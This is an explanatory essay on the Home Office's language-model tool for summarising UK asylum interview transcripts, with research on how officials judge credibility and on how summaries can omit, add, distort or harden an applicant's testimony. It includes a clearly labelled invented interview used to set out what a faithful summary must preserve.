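# Language-model summaries of asylum interviews and the judgement of credibility

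## From the interview to the decision

An asylum claim is a request for protection made by someone who fears persecution in their own country. In the United Kingdom the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, decides these claims. A central document in most of them is the transcript of an interview in which the applicant explained what happened to them and what they fear. Since April 2026 Home Office caseworkers have had a tool, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), that condenses this transcript into a short document using a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The decision often depends on whether the caseworker believes the applicant, which can depend on a date or an "I think", so it matters whether the summary preserves such details.

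### The course of a claim

A claim begins with a short screening interview, in which officials take biometric data, such as fingerprints, and collect basic facts about the applicant. Officials later compare the record of this interview with the applicant's fuller account and look for differences. The Herald reported that UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, audited the screening system in 2021 and 2022 and found its records "often incomplete, inaccurate, or unreliable".

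Months or even years later, the applicant sets out the claim in full at the substantive interview. The testimony is what the applicant tells the interviewer about their own past and fears. Lenegan (2026), in *Regular procedure*, a guide to the UK system, reports that most of these interviews take place by video, and that few adults bring a lawyer because public funding seldom covers one. The Home Office supplies an interpreter, who translates the questions for the applicant and the answers into English while the interviewer types a transcript. Under the Home Office's staff guidance, *Asylum interviews* (2025), the interviewer should also note signs of distress. The department keeps an audio recording and deletes the video. The applicant receives a copy of the transcript and has a chance to correct it.

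Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to a government description cited in the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion on the department's asylum tools. ACS is used between the transcript and the decision.

A Home Office caseworker, not a judge, grants or refuses the claim. This decision-maker is often someone other than the interviewer, and one who was not at the interview knows the testimony only through the interview record. The decision is issued in writing, and a refusal letter includes reasons.

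A refused applicant can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal within 14 days. A judge reconsiders both the facts and the law, and can hear evidence that the Home Office never had. A further appeal, to the Upper Tribunal, deals only with points of law. In 2025, by Lenegan's figures, the First-tier Tribunal disposed of 26,067 asylum appeals. Almost a third were withdrawn, mostly because the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal. Judges decided 14,117, and 39.5% of those succeeded. But an appeal is a slow way to correct a mistake in the record, and 80,333 were pending at the end of the year.

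### What the applicant has to show

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there and cannot get that country's protection. The persecution must be for one of five reasons: race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Section 32 of the *Nationality and Borders Act 2022* splits the question of whether a fear is well-founded into two stages, each with its own standard of proof.

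At the first stage the decision-maker must be satisfied of two things "on the balance of probabilities", meaning that each is more likely than not. The first is that the applicant has a characteristic that could cause them to fear persecution for one of the five reasons, or that the persecutors believe they have it. The second is that the applicant does in fact fear persecution because of it.

The decision-maker goes on to the second stage, which concerns the future, only if both pass. They then assess whether there is "a reasonable likelihood" that on return the applicant would face persecution for that characteristic, without protection. They also consider whether the applicant could move to a safe part of the country. A reasonable likelihood is a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, and a risk well under fifty per cent can meet it.

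Suppose a woman says she handed out leaflets for a banned party. At the first stage, the decision-maker considers whether she holds the party's opinions, or the police think she does, and whether she is afraid for that reason. At the second, the decision-maker considers what the police would do to her if she went back, which reports on the country can help to answer. Her account of herself therefore has to meet a higher standard of proof than the forecast of what the police would do. If the decision-maker does not believe her about the leaflets, the claim may never reach the second stage, however dangerous the country is for members of that party.

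An asylum applicant's own account may be nearly all the evidence there is. Persecutors seldom provide written proof, and witnesses tend to be in the country the applicant has left. Country reports can show that the police arrest party members, but not that they arrested this applicant. There is usually no opposing witness either. The Open Rights Group's opinion quotes Lord Justice Sedley, who said in a Court of Appeal case of 2000 that testing a claim "ordinarily involves no choice between two conflicting accounts".

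Määttä, Puumala and Ylikomi (2020) examined three Finnish cases in *Linguistic, psychological and epistemic vulnerability in asylum procedures*, one of which shows how little other evidence an applicant may have. A Georgian man said that the authorities had seized his property and that a police commander had then harassed his family. He had no documents to support his account of the seizure or of his complaint about it. He had been at work when the commander came to the house, so he could describe the central event only from what his wife had told him.

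The credibility finding is the decision-maker's conclusion on whether to believe a stated fact or the account as a whole. Decision-makers commonly base adverse findings on inconsistencies, meaning differences between two of the applicant's statements or between a statement and other evidence. Lenegan notes that inconsistencies in details often lead to refusal.

### How a language model summarises

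Some summarising software scores each sentence of a document for importance and copies the highest-scoring ones word for word. It can miss something important or take a sentence out of context, but every sentence in the summary appears in the source.

A language model writes the summary as new text, one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The software gives the model the transcript and an instruction, for instance to set out the applicant's reasons for fearing return. The model splits both into tokens and calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the first token of the summary. It picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next position until it produces a token that marks the end.

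Those probabilities depend on both the transcript and patterns the model learned from its training text. The transcript normally has more influence, which is why the output resembles it. But the procedure has no step that looks up the applicant's sentence and copies it, or that compares the finished sentence with the original. A developer can add such checks around the model.

In a parliamentary answer of 28 April 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026), the Home Office minister Alex Norris said that ACS uses a model to "extract and summarise information" from transcripts, and that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. The word "extract" may suggest copying, but the lawyers who wrote the Open Rights Group's opinion understand the tool to generate new text, as language models ordinarily do.

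A faithful summary adds nothing to the transcript, changes nothing in it and leaves out no material fact, meaning one that could change the decision or the credibility finding. The last condition covers only material facts because a summary of a fifty-page transcript must leave out most details, and some, such as the applicant's request for a glass of water, can be left out without harming anyone.

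The Georgian man's case can illustrate the ways a summary can fall short. According to the official's written record, he complained to the prosecutor to get his property back. Later the commander and two friends rushed into his home while he was at work. He said he knew this because his wife had told him. The men asked her where he was, tried to tear a child from her arms and hit her "a little on the neck", and when she screamed the neighbours came. The summary sentences in the table are invented examples.

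| Error | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out a material fact | "His wife told him that a police commander and two friends had rushed into their home." The complaint to the prosecutor, which may explain the visit, is missing. |
| Addition | The summary makes a statement that the transcript does not support | "The men warned his wife that they would come back." The record contains no such warning. |
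| Distortion | The summary changes what the transcript says | "He complained to the prosecutor after the men came to his home." The complaint came first. |
| Hardening | A distortion that turns a hedged statement into a definite one | "The men hit his wife on the neck." He did not see this; his wife told him. |

A hedge is wording that shows how sure the speaker is, such as "about", "I think" or, as here, "my wife told me". Hardening is easy to overlook because every event in the sentence comes from the transcript. The only change is that the applicant now seems to state as fact what he had said he heard from his wife. If he later told a judge that he never saw the blow, a reader who knew only the summary could take that for an inconsistency.

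### What has already happened to the testimony

All of these definitions measure a summary against the transcript. The transcript may itself differ from what the applicant said, so a summary can match it and still repeat an error made in interpreting or typing.

The Home Office requires its interpreters to keep as close to verbatim as English allows and to speak in the first person. They may not summarise, and interviewers must challenge them if they do. UNHCR audited Home Office interviews in *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), using fieldwork from late 2024 and early 2025. In its own summary of the audit, reprinted in EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*, the agency reports problems with interpreting in half of the interviews that its staff observed. Some interpreters condensed answers instead of translating them in full, and some had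 their own exchanges with the applicant. In 19 of the 60 interviews that the auditors observed or reviewed, the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end, and a summary cannot supply a reason for asylum that did not come out in the interview.

In a Swedish study, *Mediated communication with minors in asylum-seeking hearings*, Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues (2008) compared what each speaker said with what the interpreter passed on. Ten caseworkers had interviewed 26 Russian-speaking minors through 17 interpreters. The interpreters' renditions were often inaccurate. Almost half of the misrepresentations altered the content, and a third changed the type of question, so the young person was answering something other than what the caseworker had asked.

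Those are shares of the errors, not of everything said. In a companion paper on the answers alone, *Asylum-seeking minors in interpreter-mediated interviews*, Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues (2010) found that interpreters rendered most answers accurately, though the mistranslations could still substantially harm the fact-finding. The interviews took place in Sweden nearly two decades ago, with teenagers who all spoke the same language, so they cannot provide an error rate for adults in Britain now. But the two papers do show that interpreters translate most answers accurately and that their errors often change the substance of what was said.

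Hedges can also be lost at this stage. Gallai (2026) analysed discourse markers in a simulated Italian asylum interview with a Nigerian trafficking survivor. These are short expressions, such as "well" or "I mean", that signal a speaker's attitude to what they are saying. When the interpreter omitted them, those cues were lost. One simulated interview is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a model cannot preserve an expression of doubt that is missing from the written record it summarises.

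The Home Office advises interviewers that reading the transcript back may be inappropriate where "a particularly lengthy response from the claimant has been summarised", which implies that they sometimes condense answers as they type. A University of Birmingham pilot study, *Asylum interviews in the UK*, also found that the transcript is sometimes the caseworker's notes rather than a full verbatim record. In such cases, ACS summarises text that has already been condensed. It appears that people do this earlier condensing, since the Home Office stated in another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that it did not use AI software to transcribe asylum interviews. ACS was still in testing at the time.

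The transcript shows none of this, because it is in English only. Richardson (2025), in *Interpreters in UK Asylum Appeals*, looked for the effects at a later stage, in 30 Upper Tribunal decisions from 2021 to 2024. She counted 34 references to interpreters and judged that 13 concerned an issue that substantially affected the case and two concerned an issue central to the appeal. She sampled only decisions that mention an interpreter, and her "substantial" category covers even an adjourned hearing, so the figures do not show how common such problems are across all appeals.

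In one of the two central cases, an interpreter's choice of pronoun led to a finding against the applicant. The case depended partly on who had left a receipt in a bag. At the substantive interview the interpreter broke the first-person rule and said "he said he put the receipt in the bag", which could mean the applicant or some other man. The first-tier judge treated the point as central to the applicant's credibility, rejected his explanation that the interpreter had made a mistake, and found his account inconsistent. His solicitors then obtained the audio recording and had a second interpreter transcribe every question, rendition and answer. The new transcription showed that the applicant was plainly speaking of himself, saying he had put a condom in his pocket and forgotten the receipt in the bag. The Upper Tribunal accepted that the interview record was wrong and sent the case back for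 a fresh decision. A summary that copied the recorded answer word for word would have matched the interview record, so the mistake could have been found only by checking the audio.

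## How officials judge credibility, and what research says about the signs they use

The first-tier judge in the receipt case disbelieved the applicant because one recorded answer did not fit his explanation. Inconsistency is the best-known sign officials use to judge an account. They also consider how detailed the account is, how vague or unsure the applicant sounds, whether the applicant disclosed anything important late, and whether the events seem possible. Psychologists have tested some of these signs on refugees and mostly found that truthful people often fail them.

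### The official tests

British decision-makers follow the Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023). UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the department that handles claims, first published such guidance in 2012, and the September 2023 version was still current in February 2026. A decision-maker can accept a statement if it is detailed enough, agrees with the applicant's other statements, fits the available information about the country, mostly fits any other evidence, and is plausible. The guidance calls these five features indicators, and an account can be credible without meeting all of them. The decision-maker has to weigh the evidence as a whole. The applicant's demeanour at interview, such as crying or staying calm, is irrelevant.

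Decision-makers must also allow for what the guidance calls underlying factors, such as age, schooling, trauma, shame and the passage of time. In one of its examples, a 16-year-old knows only a little about what their father did in a political party, but the account is consistent and fits the country information, so the decision-maker can accept it.

*Beyond Proof* (2013), a UNHCR study of credibility assessment in European asylum systems, lists nearly the same indicators and treats none of them as decisive. Under a 2004 EU directive, a statement needed no supporting documents if the applicant had made a genuine effort to support the claim, had submitted everything available and explained any gaps, had given a coherent and plausible account that did not conflict with country information, had applied as early as possible or had a good reason for the delay, and was generally credible. The United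 Kingdom copied these conditions into its Immigration Rules and kept them after leaving the EU. Officials must give the benefit of the doubt to an applicant who meets all five. The EU's present regulation, in force since July 2026, still requires a coherent and plausible account.

### Consistency

The Home Office expects the screening interview, any written statements and the substantive interview to agree on the material facts. It tells decision-makers to focus on significant inconsistencies, meaning two pieces of evidence on the same point that cannot both be right. If an applicant says he supported the opposition and a witness says he supported the government, the difference matters. If he says he left home at around 09:00 and his wife says 09:30, the decision-maker usually need not explore it and should not treat it as material to overall credibility. The interviewer should put any important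 difference to the applicant, who may have an explanation, such as dates taken from a different calendar.

The line between significant and minor discrepancies is not always clear. In 2019 the Danish Refugee Appeals Board refused a man asylum partly because he had told the Swedish authorities that the Taliban had detained him for two years, but told the Danish authorities that it was about three. A year is a large difference, but the second figure was only approximate.

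American law lets judges rely on much smaller differences. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, an immigration judge may base an adverse finding on a minor inconsistency whether or not it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim" (Saadi, Hampton and colleagues, 2021, *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*). An American judge could therefore count the half-hour difference over when the man left home, which a British decision-maker should normally disregard. First interviews matter in the United States too. AfghanEvac, a group that supports Afghans resettling there, describes a precedent in which the Board of Immigration Appeals ordered a judge to make findings on differences between an applicant's court testimony and his earlier interview, including how he had identified the people who arrested him.

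Applicants can respond to doubts about their credibility only if they know what those doubts are. Since July, under the rule *Affirmative asylum referrals without interview* (2026), the US immigration agency, USCIS, no longer has to include a credibility assessment in the letter explaining why it referred a case to the immigration court. Applicants may therefore go to court without knowing which of their statements the agency doubted.

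All these rules assume that a true account stays much the same from one telling to the next. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, tested this on refugees who had no obvious reason to invent anything. They recruited 27 Kosovans and 16 Bosnians in England, and 39 of them completed the study. All had come through United Nations group programmes, so none had needed to tell their story to get permission to stay. Herlihy interviewed each person twice through an interpreter, three to 32 weeks apart. Each time, she asked the same 15 questions about a traumatic event, such as its date, and similar questions about a non-traumatic one. The participants rated each detail as central or peripheral to their experience.

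Every participant's two accounts differed. On average, there was about one discrepancy for every three pieces of information in the first interview (a rate of 0.32), and individual rates ran from 0.01 to 0.65. New information counted as a discrepancy, so the refugees contradicted themselves on less than a third of what they had said. But a decision-maker would notice some of the changes. One man said in one interview that the military police had "slapped around" his group, and in the other that the police had beaten them badly. The researchers suggest that his mood may have differed on the two days, which could have changed how he judged the same events.

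Details that people considered peripheral changed more than those they considered central. The difference was clear when both kinds of memory were analysed together. For traumatic memories alone, it was significant on one statistical test and narrowly missed significance on another. This finding supports the British rule on minor discrepancies and counts against the American one.

The researchers also found that, among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), those who had waited longer between interviews had more discrepancies, with a correlation of 0.70. There was no such pattern among the others. If this is right, a slow asylum system makes traumatised applicants look less truthful, and Herlihy and colleagues regard it as probably their most important result for policy. It is less secure than their other results, because they had not predicted it and acknowledge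 that it could be a chance finding. The Bosnians had also waited 159 days on average, compared with 29 for the Kosovans, and were about ten years older, so the effect of waiting is hard to separate from differences between the two groups.

The study could not establish which of two versions was correct, because nobody had a record of the original events. Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem by creating the event themselves. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, showed 80 students and employees of the University of Aberdeen a two-minute film of a man stalking a woman, then interviewed each of them twice within nine days. In the second interview, the witnesses gave on average about 15 new correct details and six new errors. They also left out about 12 correct details from the first interview. About 70 per cent of the new details were right,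 compared with 84 per cent of the details in the first interview. So a detail that first appears in the second interview is somewhat less reliable, but still more likely to be true than false.

These witnesses recalled a short film in their own language, within nine days of seeing it. Most asylum applicants have a harder task, so their accounts may well change more.

Neither study included people who were lying, which limits what the studies can show about inconsistency as a test. An inconsistency is evidence that an account is false only if false accounts contain it more often than true ones do. In a hypothetical example, a decision-maker starts by thinking that an account is as likely to be true as false. If 80 per cent of true accounts and 90 per cent of false ones contain some mismatch in dates, finding a mismatch reduces the chance that the account is true from 50 per cent to 80/(80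 + 90), or 47 per cent. If 2 per cent of true accounts and 20 per cent of false ones contradict themselves about which party the applicant supported, finding that contradiction reduces the chance from 50 per cent to 2/(2 + 20), or 9 per cent.

The research on refugees covers only the first number in each pair, the rate in true accounts. It shows that this rate is very high for discrepancies in general, so the mere presence of one is weak evidence of lying. It does not show whether some kinds of discrepancy are much more common in lies. In *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on credibility, Herlihy and Turner (2015) call this question the next big challenge. They ask, for example, whether an outright contradiction is stronger evidence than the recall of further detail.

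Officials have nonetheless relied heavily on this sign. Herlihy and Turner cite a survey of Swedish Migration Board staff that Granhag, Strömwall and Hartwig published in 2005. The most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between accounts the applicant gave on different occasions.

### Detail

The argument for requiring detail is that detail is hard to fake. Herlihy and colleagues explain that a person can reconstruct the gist of an event from general knowledge. Anyone who has read about police raids, for example, can describe one in outline. But general knowledge does not supply the colour of a particular officer's jacket, so a person who can describe the jacket seems more likely to have been there.

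The Home Office expects more detail from applicants who say they were closer to events. Someone who claims to have been a senior figure in a party should know about its leaders, policies and meetings, and a vague statement that the party wants freedom and democracy will not usually be enough. Decision-makers can also look for motives, such as why an applicant continued political work knowing the danger. Under the guidance, they cannot hold missing detail against an applicant who had little or no opportunity to provide it at interview. They also cannot reject an unusually detailed answer solely because the applicant could have learned it from public sources.

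Officials can also be wrong about the public facts they ask about. *Memory and Its Implications for Asylum Decisions* (Chaudhary, 2010) opens with a scene in which an official questions an applicant about the flag of Togo. The applicant put the star in the wrong corner but named the colours correctly, and the official insisted that the colours were wrong too.

Psychologists object more generally that strong emotion seems to improve people's memory for the central details of an event and weaken it for peripheral ones. Herlihy and colleagues cite laboratory and field studies in which witnesses to events such as armed robberies recalled more central details and fewer peripheral ones than witnesses to neutral events. An applicant may therefore remember a gun clearly but not what the man holding it was wearing.

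Some people also have difficulty recalling specific events, which psychologists call overgeneral memory. Someone asked about a particular arrest might answer "they used to come for us at night", which describes a type of event rather than one occasion. To measure overgeneral memory, researchers give people a word such as "happy" or "afraid" and ask for a specific memory that it brings to mind. In a study published in 2014, Graham, Herlihy and Brewin did this with 16 emotional words and 38 asylum seekers and refugees in Britain. Herlihy and Turner report that overgeneral memory was more common among those with PTSD and depression. The test measures how people recall their lives in general, so it does not show how much any of them could have told an official about their persecution. But it suggests that depression can make a true account sound vague.

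*A Systematic Review of Autobiographical Memory and Mental Health Research on Refugees* (Khan, Kuhn and Haque, 2021) examined 22 studies with 1,222 participants and concluded that refugees' memories were often inconsistent and less specific. However, six of the eight descriptive quantitative studies had samples that were unrepresentative or of unclear origin. The review also cites a study in which refugees with PTSD reported more information about traumatic events, even three years later, than others who had experienced trauma. Memory researchers still disagree about whether trauma usually leaves fragmented memories. Decision-makers therefore cannot assume that a traumatised person's account will be either sparse or full.

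To study memory problems in actual asylum cases, Saadi and colleagues analysed 193 affidavits, or sworn reports, that clinicians had written after examining applicants for asylum and similar protection in the United States between 1987 and 2017. The clinicians had recorded memory loss in 40 of them, about a fifth. After adjustment for age, gender and head injury, the odds of memory loss were about three times as high for people with depression or PTSD as for people without the diagnosis. One 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo described events as happening within a few months, though her own affidavit spread them over several years. The rate may be different among applicants generally, many of whom have no access to a clinical evaluation. The clinicians may also have missed memory problems that they were not looking for.

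The amount of detail in a transcript also depends on the interviewer, since some accounts lack detail because nobody asked for it. UNHCR's audit of British interviews found that the full basis of some claims was still unclear at the end of the interview. EIN reports that the Home Office responded by agreeing to improve training in questioning and credibility assessment.

### Vague and hedged answers

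None of the Home Office's five indicators concerns how sure an applicant sounds, but a hedge affects how they apply. "I think there were four men" can seem less detailed than "there were four men", and someone looking for firm knowledge may mark it down. The hedge also makes a later inconsistency less serious. If the applicant later says there were five men, the first answer was an estimate that was off by one. Without "I think", the applicant has contradicted a definite statement.

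There is little direct evidence on whether hedged statements by asylum applicants are less accurate. The Aberdeen experiment did not test this, because Odinot and colleagues removed expressions such as "maybe" and "I think" before they scored the interviews. They cite earlier research that people can become more confident when they recall the same event repeatedly. An applicant who tells the story to a lawyer, a doctor and then an official may therefore sound more certain without remembering any better. A change from "I think it was March" to "it was March" is weak evidence of either lying or improved recall.

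Applicants sometimes have to hedge to avoid claiming to know more than they do. In one case that Saadi and colleagues read, a woman from Myanmar, whose captors had put a hood over her head, knew that they had injured her but was not certain what they had used. In another, a 74-year-old Kenyan woman remembered a group of men and then waking up in hospital, and her neighbours told her that the men had knocked her unconscious.

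Vague wording can also hide something the applicant remembers clearly. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, Abbas, von Werthern and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 doctors, lawyers and psychologists who work with asylum seekers in England. One psychologist said that her clients used expressions such as "that man" or "the work" to avoid describing sexual experiences. An interviewer who does not recognise the euphemism may think the applicant lacks knowledge. The Home Office also warns decision-makers that applicants may describe torture without using the word.

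The opposite problem arises when an applicant's answer is more precise than their memory. Some of the professionals had seen asylum seekers name the month in which they escaped and later change it, because they remembered only the season. "In the spring" would have been a better answer, although it is less detailed. An applicant who gives an exact date to satisfy the official test of detail may fail the test of consistency when the date changes.

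### Late disclosure

Applicants sometimes mention the worst thing that happened to them only at a second interview or on appeal. British judges have treated early disclosure as a sign of truth. In 2010, Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner published a study of the assumptions in judges' written asylum decisions. One assumption was that a rape survivor could tell an official about the rape at the first interview.

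The Home Office no longer allows its decision-makers to reason so simply. Its guidance lists shame, fear of officials and painful memories among the possible reasons for late disclosure, and requires decision-makers to explain in the decision how they have considered them. But under legislation from 2004, decision-makers must still treat certain behaviour as potentially damaging to an applicant's credibility, such as failing, without a reasonable explanation, to answer an official's question.

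Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin (2007), in *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews*, studied 27 refugees and asylum seekers in Britain. Those with a history of sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information at their Home Office interviews than those who had experienced other violence. They were also more likely to dissociate during the interview (lose awareness of themselves or their surroundings), and they had more symptoms of PTSD and more shame. The sample is small and the participants were describing their own past interviews, but the findings suggest that people with the most serious experiences to report may be the least able to tell a stranger about them. This gives decision-makers a good reason not to treat silence at the first interview as proof that nothing happened.

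The professionals whom Abbas and colleagues interviewed gave further reasons. Some applicants feared that British officials would pass information to the authorities at home. Others did not realise that a fact was relevant, or had been asked a direct question in one interview but not in another. Men often found it especially hard to disclose sexual violence. One applicant's abuser had acted as her interpreter and controlled what the doctor heard, and her account changed drastically afterwards. One psychologist attributed small changes, such as different dates, to memory, and larger omissions to a lack of trust.

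These professionals work for or with applicants and may be inclined to interpret changes generously. The researchers also invited current and former Home Office decision-makers to take part, but none accepted.

### Plausibility

An account is plausible if it seems likely given what is known about the country and the rest of the applicant's evidence. The Home Office forbids decision-makers to reject an account solely because of their own assumptions about what a person fleeing for their life would do. They also must not disbelieve an event just because it would be unlikely in Britain, a point the Court of Appeal made in 2006. For example, a guard may let a prisoner go despite the risk of punishment.

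However, the guidance cites a tribunal case about a man who said he had pulled free of one guard, leaving his clothes in the guard's hand, evaded five more and vaulted a two-metre wall without anyone firing at him. The tribunal held that the original judge was entitled to find this too improbable. Applicants need stronger evidence when their story is less likely.

In the 2010 study of judges' decisions, some judges based their findings on ideas about how people behave. One doubted a husband's account because he had sent his wife abroad before other members of his family, including his sister, who had been raped. Psychologists cannot easily establish by experiment whom a frightened man would send first, and there is no reason to think that families in the same situation would all make the same choice. Plausibility depends more on the person judging than the other signs in this section do.

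### How an impression becomes a finding

Under the guidance, decision-makers identify the material facts and apply the indicators before reaching a conclusion, but anthropological fieldwork suggests that they can reach it earlier. In *Regular matters*, Affolter (2021) reports that caseworkers in the Swiss asylum office often told her they relied on a gut feeling about whether a story was true. One experienced caseworker said of this feeling, "And then I look for it in the text," meaning the written record of the interview. The initial intuition influenced how thoroughly caseworkers questioned the applicant and which arguments they looked for in the record afterwards.

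Affolter noticed that experienced caseworkers often shared these feelings, and agreed about whether an account was credible when she, as an outsider, could not tell. She attributes this to what they had learned on the job. Superiors seldom checked experienced caseworkers' credibility assessments because they trusted these staff to reach the right result. The caseworkers' agreement does not show that they were right, because they could share the same mistake, and they seldom find out whether a refused applicant was telling the truth.

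In Switzerland, the caseworker who conducts the longer interview usually also decides the claim, so their feeling about the applicant's credibility can come from meeting the applicant. In Britain, a decision-maker who was not at the interview has to form an impression from documents.

Research on lie detection gives little support for relying on intuition. Herlihy and Turner summarise it as showing that people are generally poor at detecting deception and that professionals are more confident in their ability. They also cite an experiment that found an overlap between the behaviour people expect from liars and the symptoms of PTSD. Decisions may also be affected by circumstances unrelated to the applicant. Turner (2015), in *Refugee blues*, cites a European analysis that found countries recognised a smaller proportion of refugees when unemployment was high, or when many people from the same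 country had already applied.

The criticism also applies to British practice. Lenegan cites *Lessons not Learned*, a 2019 report that documented flawed credibility assessments and found that the system placed an unrealistic burden of evidence on applicants. The law has since raised the standard of proof for an applicant's own account.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

If the signs are this unreliable, officials will make many mistakes however carefully they work. The Canadian legal scholar Hilary Evans Cameron starts from this point in her book *Refugee Law's Fact-Finding Crisis* (2018). A decision-maker can err by refusing someone who is a refugee or by accepting someone who is not. The burden and standard of proof determine which error is more common, though they cannot remove the uncertainty. A criminal court, for instance, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting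 an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one.

Evans Cameron argues that Canadian refugee law has never settled whether it is worse to refuse a refugee or to accept someone who is not one. Some rules, such as the presumption that sworn testimony is true, resolve doubt in the applicant's favour, while others resolve it against the applicant. A decision-maker can find legal support for either result, so two applicants with equally uncertain accounts can receive opposite decisions. She thinks the law should openly prefer to accept too many applicants, because a wrongly refused refugee may face torture or death.

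British guidance contains a similar tension. The Home Office explains the benefit of the doubt by the "grave and potentially irreversible consequences" of wrongly refusing protection, but in the same passage it reminds decision-makers that the applicant's account must be more likely than not to be true. In the invented example above, a mismatch in dates reduced the chance that an account was true from 50 to 47 per cent. That account would fail on the balance of probabilities, but it could have passed on the lower standard, which also applied to past events in claims made before 28 June 2022. When the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced, a sign that is barely related to whether an account is true can therefore decide the outcome.

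The main objection to Evans Cameron's position is that some claims are false, and that applicants have less reason to be truthful if they know that officials will resolve every doubt in the applicant's favour. The researchers who criticise credibility assessment accept that people lie. Herlihy, Jobson and Turner (2012), in *Just Tell Us What Happened to You*, acknowledge that people may have a motive to invent traumatic experiences in order to enter a country, and Herlihy and Turner say that it would be naïve to think otherwise. An official without documents or witnesses still has to decide, and needs some way to tell true accounts from false ones.

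Inconsistency can help officials detect a lie, because an applicant who has invented a brother, or hidden a real one, has to keep to that story at every interview. Abbas and colleagues describe an applicant who had survived a blood feud and falsely said that he was an only child because he thought it would strengthen his case. According to the doctor who interviewed him, the lie weakened his case once it came out.

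But the man had survived a blood feud, and exposing his lie about his family did not show that he had invented the danger. On a friend's advice, another woman said that her traffickers had brought her directly to the UK. She had been trafficked, but to a different country, where she escaped and paid a smuggler to bring her to Britain. An inconsistency can show that one statement is untrue, but a decision-maker needs a further reason to conclude that the whole claim is false. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that the importance of a lie varies from case to case, and the Home Office tells its staff not to reject everything an applicant has said because of one lie.

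Sweden has tried to improve the test. Granhag and Landström (2017) wrote research-based guidance for the Swedish Migration Agency on assessing oral statements, which are unavoidable as evidence, according to its foreword. Granhag, who had also led the earlier survey of officials' beliefs, told reporters that assessments would be fairer if officials followed the advice (The Local, *Sweden asks psychology experts to help improve asylum assessments*, 2017). Improving the test seems the most reasonable response to the evidence so far. Officials should give little weight to changes that truthful people often make, and more to contradictions that are hard to explain by memory, interpreting or fear. Researchers still have to establish how well even these contradictions distinguish lies from truth.

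### Why a summary can change the result

Decision-makers will keep using these signs because the guidance requires them to and they often have little else to use. The applicant's exact wording therefore matters even where the sign is poor evidence. Decision-makers who trust consistency too much will act on any difference in the text, and even those who know the research need the wording just as much, to tell a contradiction from an added detail or a guess from a firm statement.

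Suppose an applicant says at screening that the police arrested him in March. At the substantive interview he says, "It was spring, I think March or April." The two answers are compatible. But if a summary of the interview gives the month as April, the decision-maker sees two different months and may hold against him an inconsistency that the summary introduced.

A summary can make an account seem to lack detail in the same way. If the applicant described the police station at length and the summary records only his detention there, his account will look thin to anyone who does not return to the transcript. If he said little because the interviewer asked only one general question, the decision-maker should not hold that against him, but a summary that omits the questions does not show that he never had the chance to say more.

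## What a summary of testimony must keep

Home Office interviewers sometimes sum up aloud what the applicant has told them, for instance by asking "So you were mainly involved in distributing leaflets?" The Home Office requires them to be accurate and to check that the applicant is content with the summary. A written summary of a whole transcript must also preserve whatever bears on the signs that officials use to judge credibility.

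### An invented interview

The excerpt below and the summaries that follow it are invented. A man had his screening interview last year and is now having his substantive interview.

| No. | Interviewer's question | Applicant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Were you a member of the party? | No, my brother was. I put up posters for him. |
| 2 | When did the men come to your shop? | I think it was January. |
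| 3 | How many men were there? | Maybe four or five. |
| 4 | Who were they? | They wore ordinary clothes. Last month my neighbour told me on the phone that they were police. |
| 5 | What did they do? | They asked where my brother was. They hit me with a stick and took me away in a van. (Interviewer's note: claimant crying, ten-minute break.) |
| 6 | Please describe the place where they held you. | A cellar, perhaps under a garage. It smelled of diesel and I could hear a school bell. |
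| 7 | How long did they hold you? | Three days. No, two. Then they let me go. |
| 8 | Was it reported? | No. The newspapers never write about these things. |
| 9 | I meant, did you complain to anyone? | Yes. A lawyer wrote a complaint for me. |
| 10 | At your screening interview last year you said the police had never detained you. Why? | I did not know then that they were police. |

### The specification

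A summary must first keep the material facts. The Home Office's credibility guidance defines a material fact as one that "goes to the core of a claim", such as party membership, an arrest or torture. The beating and the detention fit this definition. The smell of diesel does not, but it could affect whether a caseworker believes that the men held him in a cellar. If decision-makers will use the summary to judge credibility, such details have to count as material too.

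Which facts are material also depends on the country. If an applicant suffered under a previous regime, for example, it may be that only the danger from the current one is material. The Home Office acknowledges that identifying all the material facts at the outset is often difficult, and tells decision-makers to keep checking whether they have overlooked any. A model that receives only the transcript lacks some of the information it needs to choose the right facts.

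The summary must also make clear who did what. The brother belonged to the party, and officials expect a member to know more about a party than someone who put up posters. If the summary called the applicant a member, officials would hold him to the wrong standard. The summary should also repeat the transcript's words for attackers and not replace them with more specific ones. The Home Office warns that torture survivors may use words such as "police" and "army" interchangeably. Interpreters may also translate the same word for a commander as "sergeant", "captain" or "leader".

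A summary should present events in the order they happened and give dates no more precisely than the applicant did. Interviewers are supposed to tell applicants that if they cannot remember an exact date, they should say what they do remember. An applicant who follows this advice may answer "I think it was January", and the summary should not turn that into a firm date.

Hedged statements are still evidence. In *Karanakaran* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that decision-makers should not ignore uncertain facts, but should give each one the weight it deserves. A summary should therefore record the number of attackers as "maybe four or five". It should also record how the applicant knows what he says. This man did not recognise his attackers as police; a neighbour told him only last month that they were.

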